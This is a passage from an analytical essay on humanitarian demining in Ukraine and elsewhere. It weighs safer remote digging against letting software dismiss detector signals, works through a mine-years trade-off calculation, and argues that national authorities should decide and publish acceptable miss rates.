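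Volodymyr Baida, the director of Ukraine's humanitarian demining centre, is more hopeful. He thinks most of the mined territory could be clear in ten years, according to Український тиждень's *Володимир Байда* (2026). Clearing all 460,000 hectares in that time would require nearly three times the September pace.

People get hurt while they wait for land to be cleared. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 5,757 people in 2023, 22% more than the year before, according to figures cited by the Institute for Security Studies and ICRC. Faster clearance could not have prevented all of these casualties, since fighters were still laying improvised devices in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali, which together had 825 casualties.

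Waiting for land to be cleared also deprives people of their livelihoods. UN in Ukraine's *Clearing the path for the future* reports that UN agencies helped release over 7,600 hectares in Ukraine in 2025, directly benefiting more than 11,500 people.

The gap between 132,076 and 4,600 square kilometres suggests that the largest savings will come from better survey. Heslop (2026), a senior UN mine action expert, makes a similar case in *Ukraine is changing the future of mine action*. He distinguishes land that might be contaminated from land that needs clearance, and sees the main challenge as finding the real risks quickly and accurately. This is an argument for gathering evidence faster, but not for letting software cancel land unless human review is what delays survey. The NPA comparison suggests that human review is not the cause of the delay.

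### Safer digging and less digging

The other part of the argument concerns deminers. According to Rabie and Basto, most of the deaths between 1977 and 2024 that demining organisations reported to an international register happened while someone was investigating a signal by hand, though they give no count. The proportion doesn't show how dangerous a single dig is, because deminers dig millions of times a year, and such a common task will account for many of the deaths even if each dig is fairly safe.

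Software could dismiss more signals so that deminers dig less, or a remotely driven machine could do the digging. Only the first option leaves uninvestigated metal in released land.

Some deminers already dig remotely. The Star's *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) describes a former civil servant and farmer who drives an unmanned excavator with a joystick, which he found hard at first. A colleague was still searching the nearby woods by hand. Rabie and Basto mention recent trials of very small excavators and of robots that dig with compressed air. They caution that affordable systems are scarce, and that terrain, transport and maintenance limit where teams can use them.

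Ukraine is also testing other machines. The Odessa Journal reports that a 2026 technology event included trials on mock farmland, forest, urban ground and battlefield, with an emphasis on remote and robotic tools. Teams also had to choose their own technologies for surveying two supposedly contaminated areas. *우크라 지뢰 제거에 드론·AI 투입…위험한 작업도 원격으로* (이, 2026), a summary in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, cites a Guardian report of 14 October 2026 that demining teams in Ukraine were using technology developed during the war. The summary mentions both safety and speed as aims, but a remote excavator may well make the work safer without making it faster.

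Safer digging weakens the case for letting software dismiss signals, because if no deminer is at risk, the main remaining reason to skip a dig is its cost. In the earlier example, where a missed mine cost $2 million, digging at a dismissed signal was worthwhile if it cost no more than about $1,120. A remote dig would therefore be worthwhile even at $1,000, which is 50 times the $20 cost of a manual one.

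New fuzes make it even more important for deminers to keep their distance. Hewitson and Timtchenko describe the POM-3, an anti-personnel mine with a probe that senses vibrations in the ground, and old anti-vehicle mines fitted with programmable electronic fuzes. Deminers used to move a suspect device remotely to check that it was safe, but some fuzes can now delay the explosion. Deminers may also have to take a device partly apart to find out how it works, which can set it off.

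Hewitson and Timtchenko also give a reason for caution about automation. They think deploying more people, machines and conventional detectors will not necessarily produce better results. Humanitarian teams have not yet encountered many of the most dangerous combinations of munition and fuze, so developers are unlikely to have images or signals of them for training. The variety may keep growing, since De Bray (2026) reports in *Deminers race to keep up with military technology* that people near the front are now making basic mines with 3D printers.

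"More machine authority" therefore covers tasks with very different risks:

| Task for the machine | What a mistake can do | Does "nothing here" release ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Dig at a signal by remote control | Wreck the machine or require another dig | No |
| Rank fields for survey | Make people on mined land wait longer | No, if teams survey every field eventually |
| Mark surface mines before a full search | Waste time or make deminers less alert | No |
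| Label buried metal as scrap | Leave a mine in released land | Yes |
| Cancel land from photographs | Leave many mines in released land | Yes |

Organisations can hand over the first three tasks to machines after fairly ordinary trials, as long as someone monitors the survey queue. Handing over the last two requires a measured miss rate.

### When delay does more harm than missed mines

A higher miss rate could still save lives if it made clearance much faster. Suppose a district has 1,000 mines. A careful method would take 20 years and miss 0.5% of them, while a fast one that lets software dismiss signals would take ten years and miss 5%. If the work proceeds steadily, the average mine waits ten years under the careful method and five under the fast one. Counting one mine in the ground for one year as a mine-year, the fast method saves

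1,000 × 5 = 5,000 mine-years on land awaiting clearance

It also leaves 45 more mines behind. If each stays dangerous for 50 years, that adds

45 × 50 = 2,250 mine-years on released land

So the fast method leads to fewer casualties unless a mine on released land is more than about 2.2 times as dangerous per year as one on land not yet released.

How much more dangerous a mine is on released land than on suspected land depends on whether people stay off suspected land. Some Cambodian farmers already cultivate it, and for them a mine may be almost equally dangerous in either place, so delay would be the greater harm. But if people stay behind well-kept signs, a mine on released land could easily be 100 times as dangerous as one on suspected land, and the fast method would be a disaster.

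The calculation also assumes that software halves the length of the whole programme. In the NPA comparison, halving the time for image analysis would have shortened the survey by only 12%. If software shortened this programme by 12%, it would save 1,200 mine-years of waiting but still add 2,250 mine-years on released land. It would then do more harm than good even if both kinds of land were equally dangerous.

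Authorities can reduce the harm of waiting without accepting more missed explosives. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's demining just got smarter* (2026) describes a digital platform of Ukraine's National Mine Action Authority that helps identify the farmland that most urgently needs demining. Authorities can also postpone clearing some land indefinitely. UN in Ukraine's *From Clearance to Outcomes* acknowledges that some land may cost more to clear than it is worth economically.

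Where people are already farming mined ground, a team could make the fast pass, remove what it finds and leave the land on the register. In the example, this would clear 950 mines within ten years, without anyone falsely assuring the farmers that the other 50 were gone. A team would have to return later.

The Slovak think tank GLOBSEC (2024) has suggested a similar "provisional" form of humanitarian demining during the war, with fresh checks after strikes. Its reason is that no land in Ukraine can gain internationally recognised cleared status while Russia keeps shelling it. A provisional status could also cover land that a team has searched by a faster and less reliable method.

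### Who may accept more misses

Software suppliers and demining organisations paid by the square metre should not make this trade-off, because they benefit from speed and don't have to live with any mines that were missed. Donors have a similar conflict of interest, since faster release lets the same money cover more land. The national authority is the natural body to decide, because it already defines "all reasonable effort" and the state remains responsible for victims after it accepts the land.

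That gives the authority the power to decide but does not make the decision fair. Faster clearance mostly benefits people at the back of the queue, while the extra missed mines endanger people who use land that teams have already released. A district-wide average does not show this difference. The authority should therefore publish the miss rate it is accepting and the time it expects to save, and consult people in both groups before it changes the rule.

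A farmer who already ploughs a suspected field may sensibly prefer a quick, imperfect search to another ten years of waiting, but he cannot accept the risk on behalf of his children or whoever buys the field later. Any provisional status would have to stay on the land register and on signs at the edge of the field, because a buyer who hears only that deminers have been there will assume they finished.
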